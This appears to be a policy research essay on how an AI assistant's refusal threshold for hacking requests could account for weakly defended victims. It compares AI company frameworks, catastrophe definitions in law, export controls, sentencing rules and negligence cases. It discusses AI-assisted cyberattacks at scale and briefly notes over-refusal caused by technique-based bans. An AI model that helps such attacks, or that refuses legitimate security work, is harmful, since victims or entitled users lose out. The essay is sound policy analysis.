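A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the wording of the High threshold vague and objects that it requires "automating", when AI might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it can replace them. The firewall attacks of early 2026 fit that concern rather well, since a person with modest skills directed the AI throughout.

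### Many small attacks

Automation can also raise the number of attacks, and tests that measure the hardest target a model can beat are bad at detecting this. Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal gang tries to break into 100 clinics a year and succeeds at two, and that each successful attack costs the clinic $300,000. The yearly loss is $600,000. The gang then starts using a model that raises its success rate from 2% to 3%. With the same number of attempts, the loss would be $900,000. But the model works unattended, so the gang can try 10,000 clinics a year. It now gets into 300 of them, and the loss is $90 million.

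The model has made the gang only slightly better at breaking into any one clinic. An evaluator who compared success rates with and without the model would find an uplift of 0.01 per attempt and might reasonably dismiss it. Nearly all of the extra harm comes from what Murray and colleagues call volume uplift.

OpenAI warns that a model at the High level could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks", and it told Axios that models able to run for longer were "paving the way for brute force attacks". Guessing passwords in bulk is one such attack, and it mainly succeeds against people who have weak passwords and no second check. But one of the two routes to High requires reasonably hardened targets. The other requires exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, and it isn't obvious whether automated password guessing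 would count. A model that could attack poor defences cheaply and continuously, but was useless against good ones, might therefore not be classed as High.

Cost is becoming less of an obstacle for attackers. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run against Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Even at ten times that price, 5,000 attacks would cost $2.5 million. If each did $300,000 of damage, the victims would lose $1.5 billion. Defenders, failed attempts and a model's safeguards would raise the real cost, but it would have to be several hundred times higher to approach the damage.

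The Forum leaves open the question of how companies should treat cumulative uplift, where many novices each become a little more dangerous, compared with uplift that lets a single actor carry out one very large attack. Companies can write a threshold for the cumulative case, as Meta had done by January with Cyber 3, which concerned widespread economic damage to "individuals or corporations" from fraud at scale. The total damage from such fraud can count even if no single victim is important or well protected.

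### What counts as a catastrophe in law

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks also served as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require the largest AI developers to explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risk, so the risks they must cover depend on how "catastrophic" is defined.

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few specified ways. For cyberattacks, it must act without meaningful human oversight. A break-in where a criminal steers an assistant through each stage, as the firewall attacker did, would probably not meet that condition,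 however much damage it caused.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act close to California's definition. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither definition refers to how rich or well defended the victim is. But the words "single incident" can exclude harm spread across many small victims, even when the total is large. If 5,000 clinics each lost $300,000 in separate attacks, they would lose $1.5 billion in total, 50% more than the legal threshold, but each incident would amount to only 0.03% of it. The same applies to deaths. If one clinic in 50 lost one patient because of the disruption, 100 people would die, but no incident would have killed more than one.

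Now suppose that all 5,000 clinics depend on the same billing company, and an AI system attacks that company instead. The clinics lose the same $1.5 billion, but in one incident, so the risk of it could qualify as catastrophic, even though the clinics are no more vulnerable and no worse off than before.

In practice, the difference between the two cases would depend on how a court interpreted the word "incident". A prosecutor could plausibly call it one incident if a single AI system attacked all 5,000 clinics over a weekend on one instruction, but not if 200 gangs attacked them over a year. A developer could also argue that income lost from cancelled appointments, which is much of what a clinic loses, is not damage to property.

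Legislators have fair reasons to set the threshold at single large events. Police, insurers and ordinary criminal law already deal, if imperfectly, with thousands of small crimes, while a billion-dollar attack can overwhelm all of them at once. It is also easier to ask a developer to foresee one terrible event than to make it responsible for a general rise in crime. And these laws govern how developers plan and report, so a developer can still refuse requests that threaten much smaller harms. But a small organisation doesn't have a billion dollars to lose, so under such a test it counts only when it is one of many victims of the same disaster.

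OpenAI's definition of severe harm sets a much higher threshold. About 670,000 clinics would each have to lose $300,000 for the total to reach $200 billion. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms.

### What users may not do

Small victims fare better under the rules on use, which are among those other measures. The critical infrastructure section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to disrupt power grids, water treatment, medical devices, telecommunications, emergency services or transport. It also forbids unauthorised access to "critical systems such as election, healthcare, or financial systems".

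The listed targets are all things that many people depend on. Including medical devices and emergency services might suggest special protection for the weak, but the list covers both the bank and the rural hospital from the earlier example, since one runs a financial system and the other a healthcare system. It reflects one part of vulnerability, the size of the loss. It doesn't consider how easily an attacker could get in or how long the victim would take to recover, so it covers a hospital with superb defences but not a food charity with none.

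A separate section of Anthropic's rules for users forbids anyone to find or exploit flaws in a system, or gain access to it, without the owner's authorisation. This applies whoever owns the system, so it covers the charity. The same section forbids automated tools for compromising "multiple systems at scale", so an attack on 5,000 clinics breaks the rules whether or not it would count as a catastrophe under California law.

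Being named in the policy makes little difference to whether a target is protected, as an older version shows. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, had a shorter list. It included healthcare databases but not healthcare systems in general, and air traffic control but not the rest of transport. It left out medical devices and emergency services. Yet a user who attacked an ambulance dispatch centre in July 2024 would still have broken the rules, because that version already banned unauthorised access to computer systems and networks. The lists are also only examples, since Anthropic introduces them with "such as".

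The longer list describes the harm better. Stealing a database exposes patients' records, but many of the injuries in hospital ransomware attacks come from equipment and services that stop working. Staff deciding which warnings to look at first could get some guidance from the list. But the stated penalties for attacking a hospital are no heavier than those for attacking a furniture warehouse. In either case, Anthropic may warn, limit or cut off the user.

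Children are the clear exception. Anthropic commits to reporting sexual abuse material involving minors to the authorities, along with cases where a minor may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse or exploitation. It makes no such general promise about other victims, and few people would object to the difference.

In 2024 Anthropic's rules on fraud banned deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", so the victim's vulnerability was part of the offence. The current version bans practices that exploit individuals, "including based on" those characteristics, so it also covers a scheme that cheats a healthy, prosperous 40-year-old. Both versions also ban scams in general, so the change probably affects few cases, but it follows the pattern of the rules on hacking, which protect everybody and mention some victims specifically.

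OpenAI sorts harms mainly by severity. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, starts with red lines against "critical and high severity harms". The examples include terrorism, child abuse, persecution and the creation of cyber, biological or nuclear weapons. Emptying a small charity's bank account would be unlikely to count as a harm of that severity.

OpenAI has other firm rules besides the red lines. It gives some instructions "root" authority, which means that neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override them. These instructions are mostly prohibitions, including on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe, directly injure people or break the law. Breaking into the charity's accounts is a crime, so a model doesn't have to assess whether the loss is severe before refusing to help. OpenAI's usage policies for customers, as revised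 in October 2025, also forbid compromising anyone else's system or property.

So both companies already give a weakly defended organisation the same formal protection as a strong one. But their bans on unauthorised access can't settle a request like the one for the password script, which is allowed if the hospital hired the user and forbidden if it didn't. Anthropic's policy expressly permits security testing with the owner's authorisation, and the company lets some users apply for looser safeguards by proving who they are. For everyone else, the model has to act without knowing whether the user has permission. The refusal threshold has to set how sure the model should be before it helps, because a rule that protects all owners equally doesn't.

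## How does export control take account of who will be harmed?

Companies that sell dangerous goods abroad face a similar problem. The buyer describes a lawful purpose, the seller can't fully check it, and the people who would be harmed by misuse have no part in the sale. Governments mostly control this trade in two ways. They require licences for listed items, such as certain chemicals, lasers and software. They also use end-use controls, which restrict the sale of any item based on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with it.

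A list is easy to apply, but it misses ordinary goods being shipped to a weapons factory. An end-use control covers those goods, but works only if the seller or the government finds out where they are going. The United States uses both, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of the Commerce Department that regulates most exports with both civilian and military uses.

### How an American company screens a sale

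The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* guides exporters through the Export Administration Regulations. Suppose an Ohio company sells software for running the hacking tools that professional testers use, and a foreign customer wants a copy.

The company first checks whether the rules apply. They generally exempt software that is already public, so if the company had posted the program online for anyone to download, it could skip most of the process. Next it looks for the program on the Commerce Control List. An unlisted product goes into a catch-all category called EAR99 and usually needs no licence. Most entries give reasons for control, such as national security, and a chart shows for which countries each reason requires a licence. Software like this needs a licence for almost every country unless an exception applies.

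The company then checks who the buyer is. It must not sell anything, even office chairs, to anyone the bureau has barred from receiving American exports. It also needs a licence to sell ordinary goods for certain uses, such as making missiles or chemical weapons.

The company also has to look out for warning signs, or "red flags". The bureau's examples include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers and a customer who wants a product without knowing how it performs. If there are no red flags, the company can generally take the customer's word without checking it. If there are, it has to ask questions. It can go ahead if the answers explain the problem, and otherwise it should drop the sale or submit the facts to the bureau. It can't protect itself by telling its sales staff not to discuss what the product is for, which the bureau calls "self-blinding".

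A company breaks the law if it goes ahead with a sale knowing that a violation is about to occur. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability", and infers that awareness when a seller consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A seller can therefore have knowledge without being certain, though a faint suspicion is not enough.

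The last step is to check whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, the company looks for an exception. If it finds none, it either applies to the bureau for a licence, with documents about the transaction, or gives up the sale. It must keep its records for five years.

None of these steps requires the company to consider how badly the victims would suffer. The knowledge standard concerns only probability. In the earlier example, 1% of the users who asked for the password script were malicious, which is far from a high probability. A seller following this standard could therefore supply both the user who named the bank and the one who named the hospital.

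The list partly makes up for this, because the company needs a licence for the more dangerous items even if it suspects nothing, and officials decide whether the risk is acceptable. In effect, the more harm an item can do, the less suspicion it takes to hold up a sale, which is roughly in line with the expected-harm formula. But the list is based on how dangerous the item is and doesn't account for whether a particular victim has good defences.

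### Where the victims come in

Officials give more weight to likely victims when they review a licence application. To promote human rights abroad, the United States requires licences for police equipment such as fingerprint computers and infrared viewers. The Bureau of Industry and Security generally looks favourably on these applications unless there is civil disorder in the country or region, or a risk that someone will use the items to violate or abuse human rights. It applies the same test to most other licensed goods that a buyer could use specifically for such abuse.

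The bureau generally refuses every application to export thumbscrews and other implements of torture, even to Canada, largely regardless of the circumstances. For covert listening devices, which in the regulation's examples include a transmitter disguised as a martini olive, the seller's business matters more than the buyer's likely conduct. The bureau generally approves exports by telecommunications companies and American government bodies in the normal course of their work, and refuses most others.

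In the European Union, end-use controls used to be about weapons. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, they covered unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, have a military use in a country under an arms embargo, or become parts for illegally exported military equipment. Article 5 of Regulation 2021/821 added surveillance technology, which the regulation defines as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" (quoted in WorldECR's *EU Council approves new guidelines on cyber-surveillance export controls*, 2024).

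The National Law Review describes the article's two main tests. A company needs a licence if its government has told it that the items "are or may be intended", even partly, for internal repression or for serious breaches of human rights and international humanitarian law (the laws of war). If the company learns from its own checks that a buyer intends such a use, it must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. "May be intended" is a much lower standard than a high probability, but it applies only after the government has notified the company.

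*Export control of cybersurveillance items in the new dual-use regulation* calls this a departure from the traditional logic of export control, because it makes human rights an important factor for a flexible range of technologies. How much the regulation protects people is less clear. The European Union (2021) says in the preamble that officials "should consider in particular" the risk of repression and serious abuses. Human Rights Watch (2026) examined official reports and data from freedom of information requests, and found serious defects in how the rules work in practice. It argues that a duty to "consider" human rights is too weak.

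EU governments apply a firmer test to weapons. Under the shared criteria in Common Position 2008/944/CFSP, they must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the arms for internal repression or serious violations of humanitarian law. The EU also treats these criteria as relevant to dual-use goods. Another criterion is whether the purchase would seriously hamper the recipient country's sustainable development. This takes account of how poor a population is, but the harm it addresses comes from spending scarce money on weapons rather than from their use.

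The most detailed test is in Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty, a United Nations treaty in force since 2014. Before allowing an export of conventional weapons, a government must assess whether they would contribute to or undermine peace and security, and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, terrorism, or transnational organised crime. It then considers ways to reduce the risk, such as programmes agreed with the importing country, and must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

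Governments don't agree on what makes a risk "overriding" under the Arms Trade Treaty. According to a voluntary guide that the treaty's members endorsed in 2024, members use thresholds such as "clear risk", "substantial risk" and "reasonable suspicion", often without defining them. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* takes an overriding risk to mean one that no precaution can substantially reduce. The clinic finds it hard to imagine an effective precaution once there is a clear risk of serious human rights violations.

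Governments also have a greater duty to investigate than American sellers do. Article 6 bans an export outright if the government knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that this knowledge includes what a government can normally be expected to know, and that governments must actively look for it. Some participants in the treaty's discussions replied that the ban requires actual knowledge.

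The fourth paragraph of Article 7 requires governments to take into account the risk that someone will use the weapons for serious violence against women or children, or against anyone because of their gender. Much of this violence would already count as a serious violation of human rights, so the paragraph mainly improves the estimate of harm by making officials look for violence they might otherwise overlook. It doesn't lower the threshold for refusal or give such violence extra weight.

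Some proposed ways of assessing this risk come closer to measuring vulnerability. Control Arms, a coalition of campaign groups, suggested that officials check how common such violence is in the importing country and how well the state can respond, including whether it enforces the relevant laws. If the police in two countries have equally good records, but only one country's courts reliably punish men who shoot their wives, the same shipment of pistols is riskier by these indicators in the country with the weaker courts, because women there have less protection. The Red Cross's questions are mostly about the recipient, including whether it has obeyed the laws of war and how it trains its forces.

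### The dispute over intrusion software

The closest precedent for hacking requests comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 40 countries that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each member then puts into its own law. In December 2013, the group added items related to "intrusion software" after reports that repressive governments were using commercial spyware against activists.

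American law defines intrusion software as software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. It must also take or change data, or make the device run instructions from outside. The controls cover products for creating, delivering or commanding such software, and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself.

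This definition covers spyware, but also much of what security researchers make. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits it, and explaining to a foreign manufacturer how the program works could count as exporting controlled know-how. The first proposal for putting the controls into American law (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2015) would have required a licence for every country except Canada. Under that rule, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's infusion pumps might have had to wait for a licence before explaining it to the company, while hospitals went on using the pumps.

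*U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, by the American law firm Akin Gump, reports that companies, universities and others objected in more than 300 public comments that the rule was too broad and would undermine legitimate security work. The bureau went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate.

The December 2017 changes exempted know-how shared for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. They also exempted know-how shared for "cyber incident response", which means sharing the information needed to deal with an attack, and software that only delivers updates with the owner's permission.

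The original rule failed because it described a technique, and attackers and defenders use the same techniques. The exemptions instead depend on the purpose and, for disclosure, the recipient. A list of forbidden techniques for an AI assistant would have the same fault and cause the assistant to refuse legitimate requests (over-refusal).

The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. It includes a licence exception that lets companies send most of these items to most buyers without applying. The current conditions, in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, depend on the type of buyer and the country. Here is how they apply to a sale of products for running intrusion software, if nothing else about the sale requires a licence:

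| Buyer | In Japan | In China | In Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, bank or insurer | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Furniture maker | No licence | Licence, unless it is for disclosing flaws or responding to incidents | Licence |
| Police force | No licence | Licence | Licence |

The exception never applies if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without permission from its owner, operator or administrator. This restriction protects every owner equally, as Anthropic's ban on unauthorised access does.

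In China, a hospital can get these tools more easily than a furniture maker can. This is the opposite of refusing a request because it mentions a hospital, but here the hospital is the buyer and presumably wants to test its own defences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) calls hospitals "favorable treatment" end users. The category also includes banks, insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, so weak defences are not the reason for the treatment. A more likely reason is that these organisations have a lot to protect and seldom attack anyone.

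The victim's identity matters in one of the rule's exemptions. Companies often need a licence to send these items to government bodies in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. But Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) explains that they can send the digital traces of an attack to the police or courts there without a licence if the victim was one of the favoured organisations, though not if it was, for example, a furniture maker. The rule therefore favours some victims by making it easier to help the people investigating the crime.

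### How much of this applies to an AI assistant

An exporter knows far more about a customer than an AI assistant knows about a user. The exporter has the customer's name and address, and the law forbids misrepresenting material facts in export documents. Governments commonly take 60 to 90 days to decide on an arms licence, according to the Arms Trade Treaty guide, and sometimes six months or more if it is sensitive. They can consult diplomats, intelligence services and human rights organisations, but the guide reports that they still struggle to get reliable information. An assistant has only a prompt and a few seconds, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to judge a user the way a licensing officer judges a buyer.

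Export officials can also learn more about likely victims from a buyer's identity than an AI assistant can from a user's. The buyer of surveillance equipment is often a government, and the likely victims are the people it rules. Officials who know the buyer therefore know a good deal about who would suffer and whether the courts would protect them. A user who asks an assistant for a password script could be anywhere and attack anyone, so even a verified identity would reveal little about the victim. The assistant has to rely on the user to name the target, and the user may lie or leave it out.

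The use of red flags carries over best to AI. An assistant could take most users at their word and ask questions when the details don't fit. Suppose a user claims to run the rural hospital's computers, then asks how to find out which firewall the hospital uses. The real IT manager would probably know, so this resembles a customer who wants a product without knowing how it performs. Naming a hospital is not a red flag by itself, because people who look after hospital computers often do so. Questions will catch fewer liars than they do in trade, because a user can start a new conversation with a better story more easily than a customer can return as a different company.

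The ban on self-blinding applies more naturally to developers. If a developer chose not to monitor for misuse so that it would never have to act on any, the bureau would usually treat that kind of choice as an aggravating factor. The exemption for public software also fits the idea of uplift, since requiring a licence does little to stop a buyer from getting a program that anyone can download. The favoured buyers resemble users with verified access, who face fewer restrictions because the developer has checked their identity and purpose, as when a verified hospital gets more help with testing its own network.

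Export control offers much less support for weighing the victim's vulnerability. American screening covers the item, the destination and the buyer's likely conduct. The human rights tests concern victims, but define them by the wrong they may suffer. A rich dissident with good lawyers counts as a victim of repression just as a poor one does. Vulnerability matters most clearly in the proposed indicators for violence against women and children, where it affects how much harm officials expect.

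The Arms Trade Treaty is therefore a precedent for an assistant to count a clinic's weak defences when estimating harm. But none of these tests requires a government to refuse one sale and allow another when the weapons would do equal harm, just because one set of victims is worse off. Domestic safety rules and criminal law are more likely to offer a precedent for giving the clinic a lower threshold.

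## How do safety rules and criminal law protect vulnerable victims?

American pesticide law comes closest to setting a lower harm threshold for vulnerable people. Regulators must make the safety margin ten times as large when infants and children may eat a pesticide, unless they have good evidence that a different margin is safe.

### An extra margin for children

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much of each pesticide can remain on food. Toxicologists test several doses on animals to find the highest one that does no observable harm. Suppose that dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The EPA usually divides it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is a daily intake limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 adds another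 factor of 10 for infants and children, which lowers their limit to 0.01.

The extra factor accounts for possible harm before and after birth, and for gaps in what scientists know about children's exposure. The EPA can use a different factor only if "reliable data" show that factor would be safe for infants and children. The agency often drops the extra factor because it considers the studies of young animals good enough. Environmental groups complain that it does so too readily.

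This margin is mostly a more cautious estimate, though it looks like a lower threshold. The legal standard is the same for everyone, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the margin makes up for missing data about one group. The EPA can remove the margin once it has those data. A regulator who believed in priority weighting, and so counted the same injury as worse when it happened to a child, would keep the margin however good the data were.

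Because children and adults eat the same apples, the EPA can't set separate residue limits for each group. The limit that protects children applies to all apples, and growers bear the cost. An AI assistant has a similar problem when a user doesn't name a target. To protect rural hospitals from a password script that works on any network, it has to be more careful with everyone who asks for one.

### When hacking becomes a felony

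Criminal law mostly deals with people who have already done harm, and it adjusts the punishment. The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is in govinfo's *Title 18*. Someone who deliberately breaks into a computer and recklessly damages it, for example by deleting files, faces a maximum of one year in prison for a first offence. If the damage has one of six listed effects, the crime is a felony and the maximum is five years. If the hacker sent malicious code and meant to do the damage, the same effects raise the maximum from one year to ten.

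The first effect is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The other effects have no dollar minimum. The second is the actual or potential impairment of at least one person's medical care, and the rest are physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, damage to certain government computers, and damage to ten or more computers within a year.

If a hacker recklessly does $3,000 of damage at a furniture warehouse, the crime is probably a misdemeanour, but the same damage at a rural hospital is a felony if it could have disrupted one patient's treatment.

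The exception depends on an attack's effect and not on who owns the computer, so I don't think the text supports reading it as a lower threshold for hospitals. It covers an attack on a software company if the company's program calculates drug doses, but it doesn't cover an attack on a hospital's gift shop. A better explanation for the exception is that dollars are a poor measure of harm to patients. A patient might die because a scan was postponed, even if the delay cost the hospital almost nothing.

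The $5,000 minimum works against small victims. Loss includes the reasonable cost of investigating the attack and restoring the system, along with revenue lost while it was down. A bank could reach the minimum for a felony by spending $6,000 on outside investigators after a trivial break-in. A food charity that loses $4,000, its entire reserve, would not meet the minimum. The charity also can't sue the hacker under the act unless the attack had one of the first five effects.

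The act protects small victims better when one hacker harms many of them. Prosecutors can add up a year's losses, so twenty charities that lose $400 each count as a loss of $8,000. Damage to ten computers is also enough, with no minimum loss. California's definition of a catastrophic AI risk, by contrast, counts only harm from a single incident.

A hacker who intentionally damages a computer, and knowingly or recklessly causes a death by doing so, can go to prison for life. It would be hard to prove that most hospital attacks caused a death. Neprash and colleagues could estimate how many more patients die, but their estimate doesn't identify which patients would have lived without the attack.

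For the lesser felonies, the hacker must have broken in or done damage intentionally, but the act does not require them to have known about the patients. The test is what the offence caused, or what an attempt would have caused if it had succeeded.

### How much a vulnerable victim adds to the sentence

The act sets only maximum terms. To choose a sentence, federal judges consult guidelines that give each crime an offence level, with longer recommended terms for higher levels. The main increase for vulnerability, explained in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Hate Crime Motivation or Vulnerable Victim* (2012), adds two levels if the offender "knew or should have known" that a victim was vulnerable, and two more if there were many such victims. Victims count as vulnerable if they are "unusually vulnerable due to age, physical or mental condition", or particularly susceptible to the crime for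 some other reason.

In sentencing for fraud or computer damage, the two levels added for a vulnerable victim have roughly the same effect as doubling the loss. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), effective 1 November 2026, a loss of up to $9,000 does not raise the offence level. Above that, each step in a table of losses adds two levels, and each step starts on average at a little over twice the amount of the one before. For example, a fraudster who takes $30,000 from a vulnerable pensioner gets the same offence level as one who takes $60,000 from someone who is not vulnerable.

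In *United States v. McKhaela Katelynn McNamara*, McNamara pleaded guilty to conspiracy in a fraud where a fake bank employee told a woman to sell her investments and move the money to new accounts. The judge added two offense levels because the woman was vulnerable, which raised the recommended prison term from 41–51 months to 51–63 months. McNamara received 51 months and challenged the increase on appeal.

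This is the clearest sign so far of a legal rule that treats the same loss as worse when the victim is weaker. But a sentence also reflects how blameworthy the offender is, and many people think it is worse to cheat someone you know to be confused. The knowledge requirement suggests that blame is a large part of the reason for the rule. If the rule were only about the victim's loss, it wouldn't matter what the offender knew, since the pensioner is just as poor either way. An assistant deciding whether to help isn't choosing a punishment, so the reasoning about blame doesn't apply to it.

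The commission also limits when the increase applies. It applies to someone who markets a useless cancer cure, because the buyers are likely to be ill and desperate. It doesn't apply to someone who sells fraudulent securities by mail to the general public when one buyer happens to be senile. A bank teller isn't considered unusually vulnerable to robbery just because of the job. And if another part of the guidelines has already raised the level because of the victim's age, the judge can't add two more levels for the same reason. A rule for an AI assistant could copy that last limit to avoid counting the harm to a hospital's patients twice.

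Courts differ over how closely a victim's vulnerability must be connected to the crime. In a 2025 ruling reproduced by Counsel Stack, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia required that the victim was vulnerable, that the offender knew or had reason to know it, and that the vulnerability helped the offender commit the crime in some way. The same court decided in *United States v. Cruz* (1997, on Hall Approved) that the offender need not have chosen the victim because of the vulnerability. Another appeals court, in a ruling on FindLaw, describes only the first two requirements.

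A weakly defended organisation would probably have trouble qualifying as a vulnerable victim, since the definition refers to "a person" and to traits such as age and physical condition. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Offenses Involving Vulnerable Victims* counts 421 cases with the increase in the 2023 fiscal year. In 391 of them, at least one victim was an individual. In the other 30, the identified victims were businesses, governments or other bodies. Judges may sometimes extend the rule to organisations, or the court records may have left out individual victims. Offenders used deception or fraud against 61% of the victims the commission studied, so the rule is more relevant to requests for help with scams than to most requests about hacking.

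Organisations get more protection from a separate rule on critical infrastructure. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to defence, the economy, or public health or safety. Its examples include power, water, banking and emergency medical services. A hacker who substantially disrupts critical infrastructure gets an offence level of at least 24, however small the financial loss. For most first offences under the hacking law, financial loss alone would produce that level only if it exceeded $5 million.

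The rule probably covers both the large bank and the rural hospital's emergency department, but it would rarely help a food charity. The manual also adds four levels for endangering an organisation's solvency, but this increase covers only financial institutions, publicly traded companies and companies with more than 1,000 employees. Small organisations have to rely on a more general increase for substantial financial hardship, which can include bankruptcy and starts at two levels for a single victim. The guidelines therefore count the failure of a small firm, but for less than a threat to a big firm's solvency.

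### How much care people owe to those who are easily hurt

Under the law of negligence, people must take reasonable care to avoid injuring others. The leading English case on vulnerable victims is Paris v Stepney Borough Council, which the House of Lords decided in December 1950. Paris worked in the council's garage, and the council knew he could see with only one eye. While he was hammering at a rusty bolt under a vehicle, a chip of metal flew into his good eye and blinded him. The council had not given him goggles, and employers didn't usually provide them for that kind of work.

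The council lost, by three votes to two. A chip was no more likely to hit Paris than any other worker, but he would lose all his sight instead of half. The majority decided that an employer has to consider both how likely an injury is and how serious it would be for the particular worker. That is close to an expected-harm calculation with the same probability and a larger loss. Goggles were cheap, so even a small chance of total blindness justified providing them.

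The council knew about Paris's eye, but the defendants in Haley v London Electricity Board, which the House of Lords decided in 1964, had never met their victim. Workmen had dug a trench in a London pavement and laid a long-handled hammer across the path as a barrier. The hammer was enough to warn people who could see, but Haley was blind, and his white stick missed it. He tripped over the hammer, and the fall left him deaf.

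The board argued in effect that it had done enough for ordinary pedestrians. The judges disagreed, because about one person in 500 was blind and many blind people walked alone in cities. The board needed to know only that someone like Haley would probably come along, and a light fence would have protected him at little cost.

Another rule is that a wrongdoer must take the victim as found. In Smith v Leech Brain, reported in 1962, a splash of molten metal burned a worker's lip. He already had a precancerous condition, and the burn triggered a cancer that killed him. His employer had to pay for the death, although a reasonable employer would have foreseen only a burn.

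In 2003, the House of Lords extended this idea to victims who lack money. In Lagden v O'Connor, a driver had damaged the car of a man who was too poor to pay for a rental car in advance, so the man used a more expensive company that gave him credit. The driver had to cover the extra cost. Courts had previously followed a 1933 decision that wrongdoers need not pay for losses that came from the victim's lack of funds.

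That change matters for small organisations, which often suffer most because they have no reserves. But the rule that defendants must take their victims as they find them applies only after a defendant has failed to take proper care. It increases what they owe but doesn't change how careful they had to be. If the driver had driven carefully, Lagden's poverty would have made no difference.

### Security rules that leave out the smallest

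Infrastructure rules instead protect people by making organisations defend themselves. The European Union's NIS2 Directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, banking, water and health to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. Member states had to put it into national law by October 2024. The directive generally covers only organisations with at least 50 staff, or with annual turnover and assets each above €10 million.

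Large organisations in the most critical sectors are usually classed as "essential" and get the closest supervision. Most others are classed as "important", and regulators normally investigate them only after signs of a problem. The maximum fine is also higher for essential organisations, at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, compared with €7 million or 1.4% for important ones.

The directive normally doesn't cover a dental practice with 12 staff, however weak its defences are. But a government can include a small organisation that is the country's only provider of an essential service, or whose failure could significantly affect public health or safety. An isolated clinic might qualify on the second ground, but the government would first have to identify it.

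The American rules for the electricity grid, written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), rank computer systems by what would happen if they failed. Systems at control centres for large areas are high impact, and those at power stations of at least 1,500 megawatts are generally medium impact. The remaining systems on the high-voltage grid are low impact and face lighter requirements. The rules mostly don't cover the local lines that carry power to homes, so they may not apply to a rural cooperative that only distributes electricity, even if the hospital depends on it.

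Ranking each site separately can hide a large combined risk. Ten power stations of 300 megawatts each add up to 3,000 megawatts, twice the medium-tier threshold, yet each could be rated low impact. An attacker who used AI to hit all ten at once could do as much damage as disabling one very large plant. NERC has drafted stronger controls for low-impact systems partly because of the risk of coordinated attacks.

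Security rules can sensibly be lighter for the smallest organisations because they would have to pay for the extra security. A 12-person dental practice, for example, might spend more on compliance than it could expect to lose in an attack. That reason doesn't apply when an AI assistant refuses to help someone attack the practice, because the refusal costs the practice nothing unless the practice itself made the request. A developer that copied the EU's size limits into its refusal rules would therefore be adopting an exemption that this reason doesn't justify.

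### Which comparison fits an assistant

| Rule | What vulnerability changes | By category or case by case | Judged before or after the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide margin | Permitted risk | By category, but data on each chemical can change the margin | Before |
| Hacking law and sentencing | Penalty | Both | After, or after a failed attempt |
| Duty of care in Paris and Haley | Precautions required | Case by case | After, by what the defendant could have foreseen |
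| Taking the victim as found | Compensation | Case by case | After |
| NIS2 and grid tiers | Security duties of the possible victim | Mostly by category | Before |

An assistant has to decide before anyone is hurt, and it can't compensate the hospital afterwards. Penalties for hackers are still useful evidence of which harms legislators consider serious, but they provide little guidance on how much risk a third party may take when it helps someone who is probably honest.

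The duty of care in Paris and Haley fits AI assistants best. It applies to people doing something lawful and useful that could injure somebody else, as an assistant does when it answers security questions. It weighs how likely and how serious the injury is against how hard it would be to prevent. It also covers both kinds of request. When a user names the rural hospital, the assistant is like the council, which knew about Paris's eye. When a user asks for the password script without naming a target, the assistant is more like the electricity board, which should have expected some blind pedestrians. Some people will run the script on networks that belong to places like the rural hospital.

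These cases also show that taking more care doesn't have to mean refusing. The council could have bought Paris goggles and kept him at work. An assistant could ask whether the hospital has authorised the test, or write a script that stops after a few attempts on each account so it doesn't lock nurses out of their records.

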